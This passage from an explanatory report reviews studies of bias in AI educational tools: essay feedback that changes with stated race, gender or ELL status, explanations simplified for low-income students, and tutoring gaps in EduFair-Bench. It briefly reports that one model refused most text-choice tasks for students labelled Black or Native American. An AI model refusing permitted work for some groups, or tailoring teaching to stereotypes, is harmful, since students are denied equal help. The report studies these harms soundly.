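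The conclusion about Black characters resembles Vassel's "against all odds" example. It also shows why counting how often a character has the starring role is not enough to detect bias. A model could make Jamal the star in half of its stories and still give him a hardship to overcome every time.

A story can also give a character the right name and a good role but get their culture wrong. For *TALES* (2025), people with first-hand knowledge of Indian cultures marked more than 2,900 misrepresentations in 540 AI stories, an average of over five per story. *TALES* also found that the models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when writing. A model that can answer a quiz question about a festival may therefore still describe it wrongly in a reading passage.

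None of these newer studies tested how models portray a star student and a struggling one, so they can't show whether current models would still make Maria the struggling student. They do show that models newer than those of 2023 still wrote stereotyped stories, at least through late 2025.

### Word problems and lesson materials

Far less direct evidence exists on word problems, although children see many more of them at school than AI bedtime stories. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), a study of AI-personalised mathematics tasks in middle school, explains why bias is likely. Models learn from existing problems, and analyses of textbooks have found cultural bias in the characters' names, the roles of men and women, and the activities shown. This is a good reason to expect models to write biased problems, but it does not show how often they do.

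The same paper cites research in which problems became harder to read after an LLM wrote or rewrote them. That could put English language learners and weak readers at a disadvantage even if the problems featured a balanced mix of characters. Suppose a teacher asks an LLM to rewrite a baseball problem so that it is about a quinceañera, the Latin American celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday. A Latina student may recognise the occasion and still do worse on the problem if the new version has longer sentences and more unfamiliar words.

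## Does written feedback change when the AI is told who the student is?

The LLMs that researchers have examined most closely write different comments on the same essay when the prompt says that the student is Black, female or an English language learner (ELL). This bias affects a child more directly than a stereotyped story does, because the child reads the comments as a judgment of their own work.

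Most of the evidence comes from *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026). Linguists call a group "marked" when society treats it as a departure from the norm. In the paper, a "marked pedagogy" is a way of teaching that a model adopts when it is told that a student belongs to such a group.

### The Stanford experiment

The three Stanford researchers ran a matched audit on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. Half were letters to a principal about whether the school should require community service. The other half used an article to argue that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform and wasn't made by aliens.

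They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and two versions of Meta's Llama, the small 3.1 8B and the larger 3.3 70B. Each model commented on every essay 13 times, using three kinds of prompt:

- The baseline prompt told the model that it was a middle school English teacher. It asked for comments on specific passages that would "best address the student's needs" and help with revision.
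- A marked prompt added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class."
- A comparison prompt added the contrasting sentence, such as "The student is White" or "The student is motivated to succeed in this class."

The ELL and learning disability labels had no comparison prompt, so the researchers compared them with the baseline. Each of the 13 prompts produced 2,400 sets of comments, one from each model for each essay.

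### Finding the marked words

That is too much text to read closely, so the researchers looked for words that a label made more or less common. For example, if a model used "polished" 60 times in 50,000 words of feedback on essays labelled Black, and 20 times in 50,000 words on the same essays labelled White, the odds of the word would be about three times as high under the Black label.

A word that appears three times under one label and once under the other has the same ratio, but that could easily be chance. To deal with this, the method adds imaginary extra uses of each word to both sides, based on how common the word is in all the feedback together. Statisticians call this an informative Dirichlet prior. Say the prior adds the combined counts, which are 80 uses in 100,000 words, to each side:

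log-odds ratio = ln(140 ÷ 149,860) − ln(100 ÷ 149,900) ≈ 0.34

standard error ≈ √(1/140 + 1/100) ≈ 0.13

z = 0.34 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 2.6

The z-score measures the difference relative to the variation expected from chance. A score above 1.96 or below −1.96 passes the usual one-in-20 threshold, so "polished" would count as a marked word for Black students. The word with three uses against one would score only about 0.6.

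Tan and colleagues ran this test separately for each model and ignored words used fewer than 30 times. Testing so many words at a one-in-20 threshold flags some by chance, but the researchers kept only words that passed in more than one model. They also removed words about the essay topics, such as "alien" and "principal", and listed the top 20 words for each label.

### What each label changed

When the prompt identified the student as Black rather than White, the models used "great", "excellent", "powerful", "our" and "systemic" more often, and "should", "unclear", "evidence" and "grammar" less often. GPT-4o wrote, "Your personal story is powerful!" GPT-3.5 suggested that community service could empower "you and your peers as young Black leaders".

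For students labelled White, GPT-3.5 advised against "informal language and first-person perspective", and GPT-4o asked for "more specific evidence from the article". So the models tended to encourage more personal writing from Black students and less from White students. The advice to White students was closer to the Mars assignment, which asked for evidence from the article.

Feedback to students labelled Hispanic commented more on language, with words such as "English", "vocabulary" and "formal", and more on family. In one essay, the writer mentioned having other important things to do, and GPT-4o suggested "family responsibilities" as an example. Feedback to students labelled Asian more often used the words "respect", "academic" and "mindful". GPT-4o told one student labelled Asian to capitalise "I" in order to "show self-respect and attention to detail".

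Comments to girls were more personal and emotional. Llama 3.1 wrote, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and GPT-3.5 used the phrase "girls like us". Boys got more requests for evidence and reasoning.

The labels for motivation and achievement had similar effects on tone:

- **Unmotivated:** enthusiasm and shared effort, as in "Interesting start! Let's try to use evidence from the article".
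- **Motivated:** direct requests for refinement, such as to rephrase a sentence "for clarity and correctness".
- **Low-achieving:** short corrections, such as "Please fix the spelling error in 'loooked'."
- **High-achieving:** praise for "a compelling argument", followed by a suggestion to address counterarguments.

With the learning disability label, the models used simpler words and often asked for shorter sentences.

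Tan and colleagues conclude that several groups of students received more praise (positive feedback bias) and less substantive criticism (feedback withholding) than others did for the same work. These groups include students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled.

The word lists support this better for some groups than for others. The Black list combines extra praise with fewer words of criticism, which is the pattern both biases would produce. The Hispanic list has hardly any praise and looks more like the ELL list. The paper also says that feedback to Black students assumed limited ability in English, but only the word "polished" supports this. "Spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were all less common under the Black label than under the White one.

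### The same habits in teachers

Psychologists found both biases in people first. Tan and colleagues cite Harber and colleagues (2012), who gave a poorly written essay to 113 White teachers in two American public school districts. Each teacher believed that the writer was a Black, Latino or White student. Teachers gave more praise and less criticism to the supposedly Latino student than to the supposedly White one. They did the same for the supposedly Black student only if they had little support from colleagues and administrators at their school. Croft and Schmader (2012), whom Tan and colleagues also cite, link withheld criticism to evaluators' fear of appearing racist.

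That fear can't explain why an LLM's comments change, because an LLM has no reputation to protect. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". This is plausible, since they are trained on human writing, but the experiment did not trace any of the wording to its source.

A teacher who writes kind comments about a student's work may not think highly of it. Quinn (2022) had teachers grade versions of a second-grader's story that differed only in the names of the writer's brother and his friend. According to The Hechinger Report, 35% of teachers judged the story to be at grade level or above when the brother was called Connor, against about 30% when he was called Dashawn. Human teachers may therefore praise a Black child's writing more in their comments and still rate it lower. Harber studied different teachers doing a different task, so the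 two results don't show that the same person does both.

### How large the changes were

To measure the size of each shift, Tan and colleagues calculated the percentage of words in the feedback that came from a label's top 20, leaving out topic words and very common words such as "the". They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The other factors included the essay's score, the writer's real background, the assignment and the model. Adding their estimates to the baseline average gives these percentages:

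| Label and its word list | No label | With the label | With the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELL | 4.9% | 8.7% | – |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | – |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |
| Low-achieving | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high-achieving) |

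The Black label nearly tripled the use of its marked words, but this added only about two such words in every 100. The female label had a much smaller effect, adding about one word in every 170, even though "girls like us" is one of the most striking phrases in the paper. A teacher reading comments on a single essay would probably notice neither change.

The last row shows that feedback written without a label was closer to the feedback for students labeled low-achieving than to the feedback for those labeled high-achieving. When a teacher tells the AI nothing about a child, the comments are still fairly corrective, but the same essay gets noticeably fewer corrections if the child is described as a high achiever.

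Telling the AI that the student was White also made the words on the Black, Hispanic and Asian lists slightly more common than they were with no label. Any mention of race seems to prompt some language about identity. But the researchers did not try an irrelevant label, such as "The student is left-handed", so adding any sentence about the student might have affected how often these words appeared.

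### Problems with the measurement

Part of the rise in the table comes from how the researchers chose the words. For each label, they picked 20 words that were unusually common in the feedback with that label, then measured how common those words were in the same feedback. Even if the label had no effect, some words would appear more often in one batch by chance, and picking those words would make that batch score higher. The researchers could have avoided this by choosing the words from the feedback on half of the essays and measuring them in the feedback on the other half.

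Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the words had to pass in more than one model and the themes were similar in all four. The direction of most of the shifts is therefore credible, but the percentages probably overstate their size. The small rise under the White label is probably not overstated, because the researchers picked race-linked words that were rarer under that label than under the other one, which made such a rise harder to find.

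The paper also reports that labels often affected the feedback about ten times as much as the student's real characteristics or the quality of the essay did. But the researchers built the word lists to pick up differences between labels, and a list built to separate good essays from bad ones might have given a very different ratio.

Word counts also measure teaching only indirectly, because a word like "evidence" can appear in praise ("strong evidence") or in criticism ("you need evidence"). The researchers read the words in context and agreed on what they meant, but they worked together and knew which label each list belonged to. A stronger test would have English teachers rate the comments without knowing the label, then count how many comments gave the student something substantial to improve.

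The assignment also affected the feedback. When the researchers analysed the community service and Mars essays separately, the top words for motivation, achievement and learning needs overlapped by 63% to 72%, but those for race and gender overlapped by only 24% to 38%. Some of the mismatches were near-synonyms, but a letter about helping the community gives a model much more opportunity to mention leadership and family than an essay about a hill on Mars.

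Finally, the prompt asked for comments that address "the student's needs" and then stated the student's race, which may have encouraged the model to treat race as a need. Race might affect the feedback less in a product that lists it among 30 other fields in a student profile.

### Language help for English language learners

Some of the extra grammar help for students labelled ELL may be justified. But all 600 essays received the ELL label in one of the runs, including those by fluent writers. With that label, the models commented more on spelling, verb tenses and apostrophes, even though the essays had the same number of mistakes. They also used the words "evidence", "claim", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less. This is much harder to justify, because students learning English need to learn how to argue as much as anyone else does.

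In *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, Tan (2026) accepts that a teacher who knows a student well might reasonably focus on language mechanics or lead with encouragement. She objects that the models do this to "every student who shares a label".

A teacher can personalise feedback without using such a label. In *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026), Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, says she might tell her AI writing coach that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five.

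### When the prompt only implies race

Tan and colleagues point out that a tool connected to a school's records could receive a student's race without a teacher typing it in. Most companies don't publish their prompts, so it is unclear how often this happens.

The Stanford team also repeated the experiment with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of labels. The words on the Black list appeared more often with names common among Black Americans, and the words linked to learning disability and low motivation appeared slightly more often with names that were not White or not male. But these effects were smaller, less consistent and noisier than those of the stated labels. The name results are a better guide than the table to what happens when a teacher pastes in an essay with the student's name at the top.

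Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024), in *Implicit bias in large language models*, seem to have found that implied race affected ChatGPT 3.5's scores more than stated race. They gave it identical passages with different descriptions of the student. Scores did not differ significantly between "Black" and "White" students, but they did when the descriptions only implied race. In an example from *AI in education*, an article from Warr's university, NMSU, the description "inner-city public school" led to lower scores than "elite private school". Those phrases also suggest family income and school quality, so race may not explain the gap.

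The bias was also more likely to appear when the descriptions changed within a single chat. This could affect a teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one conversation.

Both results can be true because Warr's team measured scores and the Stanford team measured words. A model might give Black and White students the same mark and still write them different comments. Warr's team suspects that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to avoid unequal treatment when a prompt states race, but has no proof. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found more generally that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still have implicit biases.

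Warr said in the university article that when the prompt states race, the model "uses less confident language and more analytical language with White students". The analytical language fits the Stanford finding that White students got more comments on argument and evidence. The article gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown. Her comments appear to come from tests done after the 2024 experiment, whose published abstract reports on scores.

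Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, describe work by Warr's team a little differently, saying that privileged students often got encouraging, open-ended comments and marginalised students got more directive ones. The Stanford results for high and low achievers show a similar pattern, but the results for race do not, since feedback for students labelled Black contained more praise and fewer uses of "should".

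#### Rap, classical and country music

Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) tested a much subtler cue in *Gen AI is Racist. Period*. They wrote a short passage about getting ready to study and changed one word, so that the student listened to either rap or classical music. They sent each version to five models 50 times and asked for a score and personalised feedback. Claude Opus wrote its feedback at an average reading level of grade 9.2 for the classical fan and 8.3 for the rap fan. The other four models showed no significant gap, and Gemini's feedback was slightly harder to read for the rap fan.

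Some readers objected that the models might have been reacting to the many online claims that classical music is good for the brain, rather than to race. *Racist or just biased?* (Warr, Mishra and Oster, 2024) tested this by replacing classical music with country music, which Americans also tend to associate with White listeners. The effect disappeared, and Claude's feedback was at grade 8.5 for country and 8.3 for rap.

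This makes race a weaker explanation than the first title suggests. Social class or the prestige of classical music would explain both results better. The team replied that this prestige itself has racial roots, which may be true, but the experiment can't test that historical claim.

### Do newer models do this?

No one appears to have repeated the Stanford experiment on newer models. The four models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them several times. Tan and colleagues argue that larger or better-designed models won't solve the problem by themselves, but their data can't confirm this.

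Du and colleagues ran the closest test. It covered only gender, but its six models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used 600 real student essays that contained gendered words. In one experiment, they told the models in the prompt that the writer was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. In the other, they kept the prompt the same and swapped gendered words inside the essay, so that a friend who dreamed of becoming a "seagoing cowboy" became a girl who dreamed of becoming a cowgirl.

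They turned each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the distance between the versions. Replacing John with Emily made a difference in three models:

| Model | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.19 |

The other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, showed no detectable change. The effect was smaller in GPT-5 mini than in GPT-4o mini, which might be a sign of progress. But the prompts changed the type of school along with the student's gender, so the effects in the table may partly reflect how the models write about single-sex schools.

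Replacing male words in the essay with female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, with an effect size of d = 0.26 to 0.29. The reverse swap made no significant difference on the same measure, and the reason is unclear.

The distances make the effect sizes difficult to trust. Two sets of feedback on the same unchanged essay should be much closer together than feedback on different essays, but for GPT-5 mini, the average distance was 0.1610 for the same essay and 0.1612 for randomly shuffled pairs.

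A distance also doesn't show which version is better, so the researchers read samples of the feedback from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. Like the Stanford team, they found that girls got warmer and more personal comments. They also concluded that girls got more orders, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while boys got more suggestions.

The evidence for that second conclusion is weak. GPT-4o mini's rate of wording that supports a student's independence was 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. In the Stanford experiment, softer words such as "consider" and "may" were more common for girls, and "try" was more common for boys.

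*Feedback or Filtering?* (2026), a conference paper, compares the feedback that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V2 gave on 652 short pieces by adolescents, with and without details about the writer such as race, gender identity and religion. The people who classified the comments did not know which ones were generated with those details, a precaution the Stanford team did not take. When given the details, the models commented more on grammar, structure and clarity and less on emotional expression.

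This is almost the reverse of the Stanford result, where comments became more personal when the student was labeled Black or female. The tasks may explain the difference, since these models had to justify a score for personal writing, while the Stanford models had to help a student revise an argument. The paper also combines the results for all the groups, so it shows that identity details change what a model comments on, but it can't show which students get worse feedback.

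## Do AI tutors explain and guide differently for different groups?

LLMs explain the same topic in simpler or harder language when only the prompt's description of the student changes. They do this most reliably for income, giving simpler explanations to students described as poor. There is weaker evidence that they also guide students through a problem differently. This bias may be harder to notice than bias in essay feedback, because the student has not yet produced work that would show the explanation was too easy.

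### Choosing and writing explanations

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* and used three of them, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, in every experiment. In each prompt, they told the model that it was teaching a subject to a certain kind of student, such as "a low-income student". They used 27 labels for race, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin and income, one at a time. They also used reference labels such as "beginner" and "expert", for which the right order is obvious.

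The models had two tasks. In the choosing task, they picked the ready-made explanation that best suited "the student's experience and prior knowledge" from several options. Some of the options came from News in Levels, a site that publishes each news story at three levels for people learning English. In the writing task, the models wrote their own explanations of 207 subjects, and the researchers estimated the US school grade needed to read each explanation.

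When writing, all three main models followed stereotypes about disability, income and national origin. The results for race and gender were mixed, and some models reversed the usual stereotype.

When choosing texts for students, the models often went against stereotypes. GPT-4o picked harder texts for physically disabled and neurodivergent students than for able-bodied and neurotypical ones, although it wrote simpler explanations for disabled students. The same model could therefore be biased in one direction in a product that selects lessons from a library and in the opposite direction in a product that writes its own.

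There is reason to trust the writing task more than the choosing task. In the choosing task, many models picked easier texts than expected for students labelled "expert". GPT-4o's justification was that advanced students are best suited to "high-level" explanations, which can mean either difficult explanations or broad overviews. In the writing task, the reference labels came out in the right order, from about grade 7 for a child to about grade 20 for an expert.

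In nearly every experiment, the models treated the label "high-income" much like the reference label "expert", and "low-income" much like "beginner".

The content of the explanations changed too. When explaining exchange rates, GPT-4o used a trade of apples for oranges with a low-income student but mentioned international business and investments to a high-income student. A Christian student who asked about plumbing was told that clean water is a gift from God. All the models often replied to the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English.

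Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any text in more than 90% of cases when the student was labeled Black or Native American, and in fewer than 20% of cases for every other label. A student who gets a refusal gets no explanation, which is a quality-of-service harm. The researchers removed these refusals before calculating their bias scores, so the scores do not reflect this harm.

### Two scores for bias

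Weissburg and colleagues used two scores to compare attributes such as income and religion. Both start by converting each label's average into a z-score, the distance from the mean of all the labels for that attribute, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose a model writes at these average grade levels:

| Label | Grade level | Distance from the mean | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 6 | −2 | −1.22 |
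| Middle income | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| High income | 10 | +2 | +1.22 |

The standard deviation here is √((4 + 0 + 4) ÷ 3) ≈ 1.63. Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average size of the z-scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the highest z-score minus the lowest:

MAB = (1.22 + 0 + 1.22) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.82

MDB = 1.22 − (−1.22) ≈ 2.45

Across the three main models, income had the highest MAB, and income and disability had the highest MDB. Race and sex or gender had the lowest scores on both.

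This ranking does not show which attribute changed the explanations most. If the grade levels in the table were 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2, the formulas would still give 0.82 and 2.45, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the gaps. A difference of four school grades would therefore get the same scores as one too small to notice. The highest possible MDB also rises with the number of labels, from 2.45 with three to 4.47 with ten.

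The study's other results don't depend on these scores. For almost every attribute, a separate significance test found that differences this consistent would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. So the models did respond to the labels, and the writing task shows in which direction.

### Income in India and the United States

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps in school grade levels, which are easier to interpret. It also gave the models fuller profiles, such as a low-income Black male student from a rural area who had gone to a public school and now attended an Ivy League university. All the invented students were at college, so the results are only indirect evidence about children.

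The researchers wrote 100 American and 100 Indian profiles and tested four models. In the writing task, the models explained competition mathematics problems and questions from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. These are the average grade levels of the exam explanations for American profiles:

| Model | High income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12.78 | 10.99 | 1.79 |
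| GPT-4o | 11.84 | 11.07 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.23 | 10.62 | 0.61 |

The fourth model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed no significant income gap for American profiles, but it did show one for Indian profiles on the mathematics problems, with explanations at a grade level of 8.07 for high-income students and 7.43 for low-income students. Income therefore affected all four models, but not in every test.

Other attributes had less consistent effects. GPT-4o mini explained the exam problems at a grade level of 11.33 to able-bodied American students and 10.57 to disabled ones, while GPT-OSS 20B used slightly harder language for disabled students. Qwen wrote at a grade level of 12.31 for White students and 11.71 for Black students, while GPT-OSS 20B used slightly harder language for Black students.

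For Indian students, the models' explanations also varied with the language in which the student was taught. Qwen's exam explanations had an average grade level of 12.12 for students from English-medium schools and 11.49 for students taught in Hindi or a regional language. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English may help some of these students. But the profile did not include how well they read English.

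Two profiles could differ in several ways at once, so this was not a strict matched audit. For instance, the high-income profiles might have included more students at prestigious colleges. The researchers also varied one attribute at a time, and the effects of income, disability and college prestige went in the same direction, so the mix of profiles probably does not explain the income gap.

Another reason to give the choosing task less weight is that the models hardly agreed with one another. When acting as the teacher, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 20B picked the same difficulty level for an American student 22% of the time, compared with 21% expected by chance.

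### Do disadvantages compound?

A student can be poor, disabled and at a less prestigious college all at once. Gupta and colleagues report a gap of up to 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles. They conclude that the combined effect of several disadvantages is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Their results for income and disability let readers check this. GPT-4o mini explained the exam problems at these average grade levels:

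| | No disability | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 11.33 | 10.70 |
| Low income | 10.65 | 9.87 |

Low income alone lowers the level by 0.68 grades, and disability alone lowers it by 0.63. If the two effects added up, the level for a student with both labels would be 1.31 grades lower than for a student with neither. The actual gap is 1.46 grades. The extra 0.15 is smaller than the margin of error, so chance could easily explain it.

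For college prestige and income, by contrast, the combined gap was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The gap between high-income students at an IIT, one of India's elite engineering institutes, and low-income students at a state college was 1.15 grades, while the separate effects add up to 1.30.

The best hint of compounding involves caste. Disability lowered the level by 1.06 grades for students from the Scheduled Tribes, an official category of disadvantaged groups in India, and by 0.54 to 0.74 grades for students in the other caste categories. But the gap for the Scheduled Tribes is the largest of several, so it is probably large partly by chance.

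The effects of these labels mostly seem to add up rather than multiply. That is still a serious problem for a student with several labels, and an audit that tests only one label at a time will underestimate it.

### What does a grade level measure?

Both teams estimated grade levels by averaging three readability formulas. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

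Teaching can be more demanding even when its language is at a lower grade level. If a child is stuck on 1/3 + 1/4, one tutor might write, "Determine the lowest common denominator, then perform the addition." At nine words and 20 syllables, this sentence is at about grade 14. Another tutor might write, "Which size of slice can you cut both pies into?", which has ten words but only 11 syllables and is at about grade 1. The second tutor demands more because it asks the child to find the key idea, while the first only names a procedure.

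Readability formulas also work poorly for mathematics, because equations and symbols distort the counts of words and sentences. The scores for GPT-4o mini's explanations to American students ranged from grade 1 to grade 29.

Gupta and colleagues' showcase example has the same problem. Qwen explained one physics problem to two Indian students, writing at a grade 18.66 reading level for a high-income student at an IIT and at grade 8.42 for a disabled, low-income student at a state college. The harder version opens with a long passage about the student's "prestigious institution", which raises the reading level but teaches no physics. The simpler version explains what a capacitor does and what a phase angle is.

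Both versions then make the same mistake. They subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 and get 100 volts for the capacitor. Voltages in this kind of circuit don't add up that way, and the correct figure is about 173 volts. The two versions differ by ten grades in readability, but readability scores don't measure whether an explanation is correct.

The simpler reply might still have helped its reader less. The researchers limited both replies to the same length, and the simpler one ran out of space explaining basic concepts before it reached the final answer.

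Simple wording can help a student who reads poorly or is new to a topic. These audits show that whether a model uses it depends partly on labels such as income. Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level of complexity teaches best.

### Whole tutoring conversations

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) examined what tutors do over a whole conversation. Five LLMs tutored a Grade 8 or 9 student, played by another LLM, in mathematics, physics or chemistry. The student struggled with the material, had little motivation and often asked for the answer. The tutors had instructions to guide the student without giving the answer away.

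Only the tutor received information about the student's background. It learned one of nine things:

- the student was female or male
- the student was native-born or an immigrant
- the student's first language was English or another language
- the student's family was low-income, middle-class or high-income

A separate LLM then judged whether each of the tutor's turns addressed the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into smaller steps, left the student with something specific to do, and corrected mistakes gently. Its judgements agreed well with those of three researchers on a sample of 180 turns. These criteria reflect good teaching much more closely than a readability score does.

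To compare two groups, the researchers matched conversations about the same question and ranked the differences by size. They then calculated an effect size:

r = (sum of ranks where group A scored higher − sum of ranks where group B did) ÷ sum of all ranks

Suppose the groups differ on four questions, ranked 1 to 4. If group A scores higher on the questions ranked 1, 3 and 4, then r = (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. A value of 0 means the differences balance out, and 1 or −1 means they are all in the same direction. The researchers treated 0.10 or more in either direction as large enough to matter.

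For their main results, they ignored the plus and minus signs and averaged across the five points. Averaging those results again across the five tutors gives this table:

| Subject | Gender | Income | First language | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Chemistry | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Physics | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

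On these averages, first language has the largest gap, but the gap for immigration is no larger than the gap for income. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender and income. Their conclusion relies heavily on one tutor, DeepSeek-R1 70B, whose physics gaps were 0.28 for language and 0.22 for immigration.

The labels also affected different tutoring behaviours in different subjects. In mathematics, they mainly changed how well tutors broke down the problem and gave the student a next step. In physics and chemistry, they had more effect on the tone of corrections and on whether the tutor addressed mistakes. This may be because the mathematics problems needed several steps, while many of the science questions only required naming a concept, such as a state of matter, so there was less to break down.

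### Why the averages never reach zero

Ignoring the signs creates a problem, because an average of absolute values stays above zero even if a tutor has no bias. Suppose a tutor treats two groups identically, and chance alone produces these effects on the five points:

+0.12, −0.08, +0.05, −0.15, +0.10

Their ordinary average is 0.01, which correctly suggests no bias. Without the signs, the average is 0.10, which meets the researchers' threshold.

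This error shrinks as the number of questions grows. Even with no bias, the average absolute effect would be about 0.03 with 900 questions, 0.04 with 500 and 0.075 with 150. It would be higher if the two groups often tied. Zhao and colleagues used 907 mathematics questions and 500 in each science for most tutors. To save money, they tested GPT-5 mini on only 272 in mathematics and 150 in each science. Its gaps therefore look larger than they would have with the full set, and many of the smaller numbers in the table could be mostly noise. Running each conversation twice with the same label would have shown how much noise there was.

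The paper's confidence intervals don't settle the matter, because they don't seem to reflect the amount of data. An effect of 0.110 has almost the same interval for DeepSeek-R1 on 907 questions as for GPT-5 mini on 272, when the interval for the smaller sample should be clearly wider.

Absolute values also hide which group a tutor favours. These are the signed effects of the student's first language on whether the tutor addressed mistakes in physics:

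| Tutor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.07 |
| TutorRL-7B | +0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | −0.63 |

The average absolute effect is 0.30, one of the largest in the study, but which group is favoured varies between tutors. This inconsistency is bad for students, who could gain or lose depending on the product their school buys. The result is not evidence that AI tutors in general neglect students who speak another language at home.

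Gender had a more consistent effect on the same behaviour. In physics, all five tutors addressed one gender's mistakes less often. But the paper doesn't specify which group a plus sign favours, so we can't tell whether that was girls or boys.

### Does training a model to teach remove the bias?

One of the tutors, TutorRL-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5 7B that its developers trained further with rewards for good teaching. Comparing it with the original shows what this training did to the gaps. These are the average absolute effects across the three subjects:

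| Label | Qwen2.5 7B | TutorRL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Income | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| First language | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Three gaps shrank, but the language gap grew in all three subjects. Zhao and colleagues describe this as redistributing bias rather than removing it. That fits, although the average gap across all four labels fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is unclear whether other teaching-specific training would have the same effect.

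More capable models did not have smaller gaps either. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker tutors, exceeded the 0.10 threshold in only one of 12 combinations of subject and label. But the simulated student also ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and a tutor may behave differently with a copy of itself than with a child.

### Names and mistaken gender

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the labels with four names: Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon. The average effect was 0.14 in physics and about 0.07 in each of the other subjects. Physics and chemistry had the same number of questions, so sample size doesn't explain why the effect was larger in physics than in chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.21 in physics when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity, although explicit labels had barely changed its responses. Warr's team saw a similar pattern in ChatGPT's scores.

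The result may depend on the particular names, however, because the study used only one for each combination of gender and ethnicity. None of the names was typical of Black or Latino students, so the test can't show how the tutors would treat a student named Lakisha or Juan. The study didn't test dialect either, because all the conversations used the same simulated student.

In another test, the researchers told the simulated student its gender and told the tutor either the same gender or the opposite one. The gap between girls and boys was larger when the tutor was told the wrong gender in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. For Qwen2.5 7B in mathematics, the gap rose from 0.07 to 0.24. The researchers see this as evidence that the tutor is a major source of the bias.

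Another possible explanation for the result is that the simulated student was also acting on stereotypes. Suppose a tutor's score rises by 2 when the tutor believes the student is a girl, but falls by 1 when the simulated student believes it is a girl, perhaps because the student then replies differently. The gap is 1 when the two beliefs match, because the effects partly cancel, and 3 when they differ, because the effects add up. If only the tutor's belief mattered, the gap would be 2 in both cases.

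Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated students differ from real ones in the mistakes they make, how long they persist and how they ask for help, which is one reason to be careful about applying the results to children. They used simulated students partly to avoid exposing children to biased teaching.

All three audits also tested general or research models rather than the products schools buy. Zhao and colleagues cite Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, as evidence of demographic bias in commercial tutors already in use.

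### Why do the audits point to different groups?

Income stood out in the studies by Weissburg's and Gupta's teams, while Zhao's team found the largest average gap for first language. The results differ partly because the teams tested different labels. Weissburg's team did not include first language. Gupta's team did not include it for American students, but their Indian profiles specified the language of schooling, which did affect the explanations.

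The studies also gave their models different instructions. Weissburg's and Gupta's teams asked for an explanation that suited the student's "experience and prior knowledge". If the prompt contains no test scores or schoolwork, a model can infer that knowledge only from the label, and "high-income" may suggest a better education. Zhao's team asked the tutor to guide the student to the answer, without asking it to estimate what the student already knew. Their tutor could also learn about the student from the student's replies.

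What the researchers measured may also matter. A student's first language obviously affects how a tutor should phrase a question or a correction, which would affect several of the points in Zhao's study. Family income doesn't obviously affect phrasing in this way, but it may still influence how advanced the tutor's vocabulary is, which a readability formula measures.

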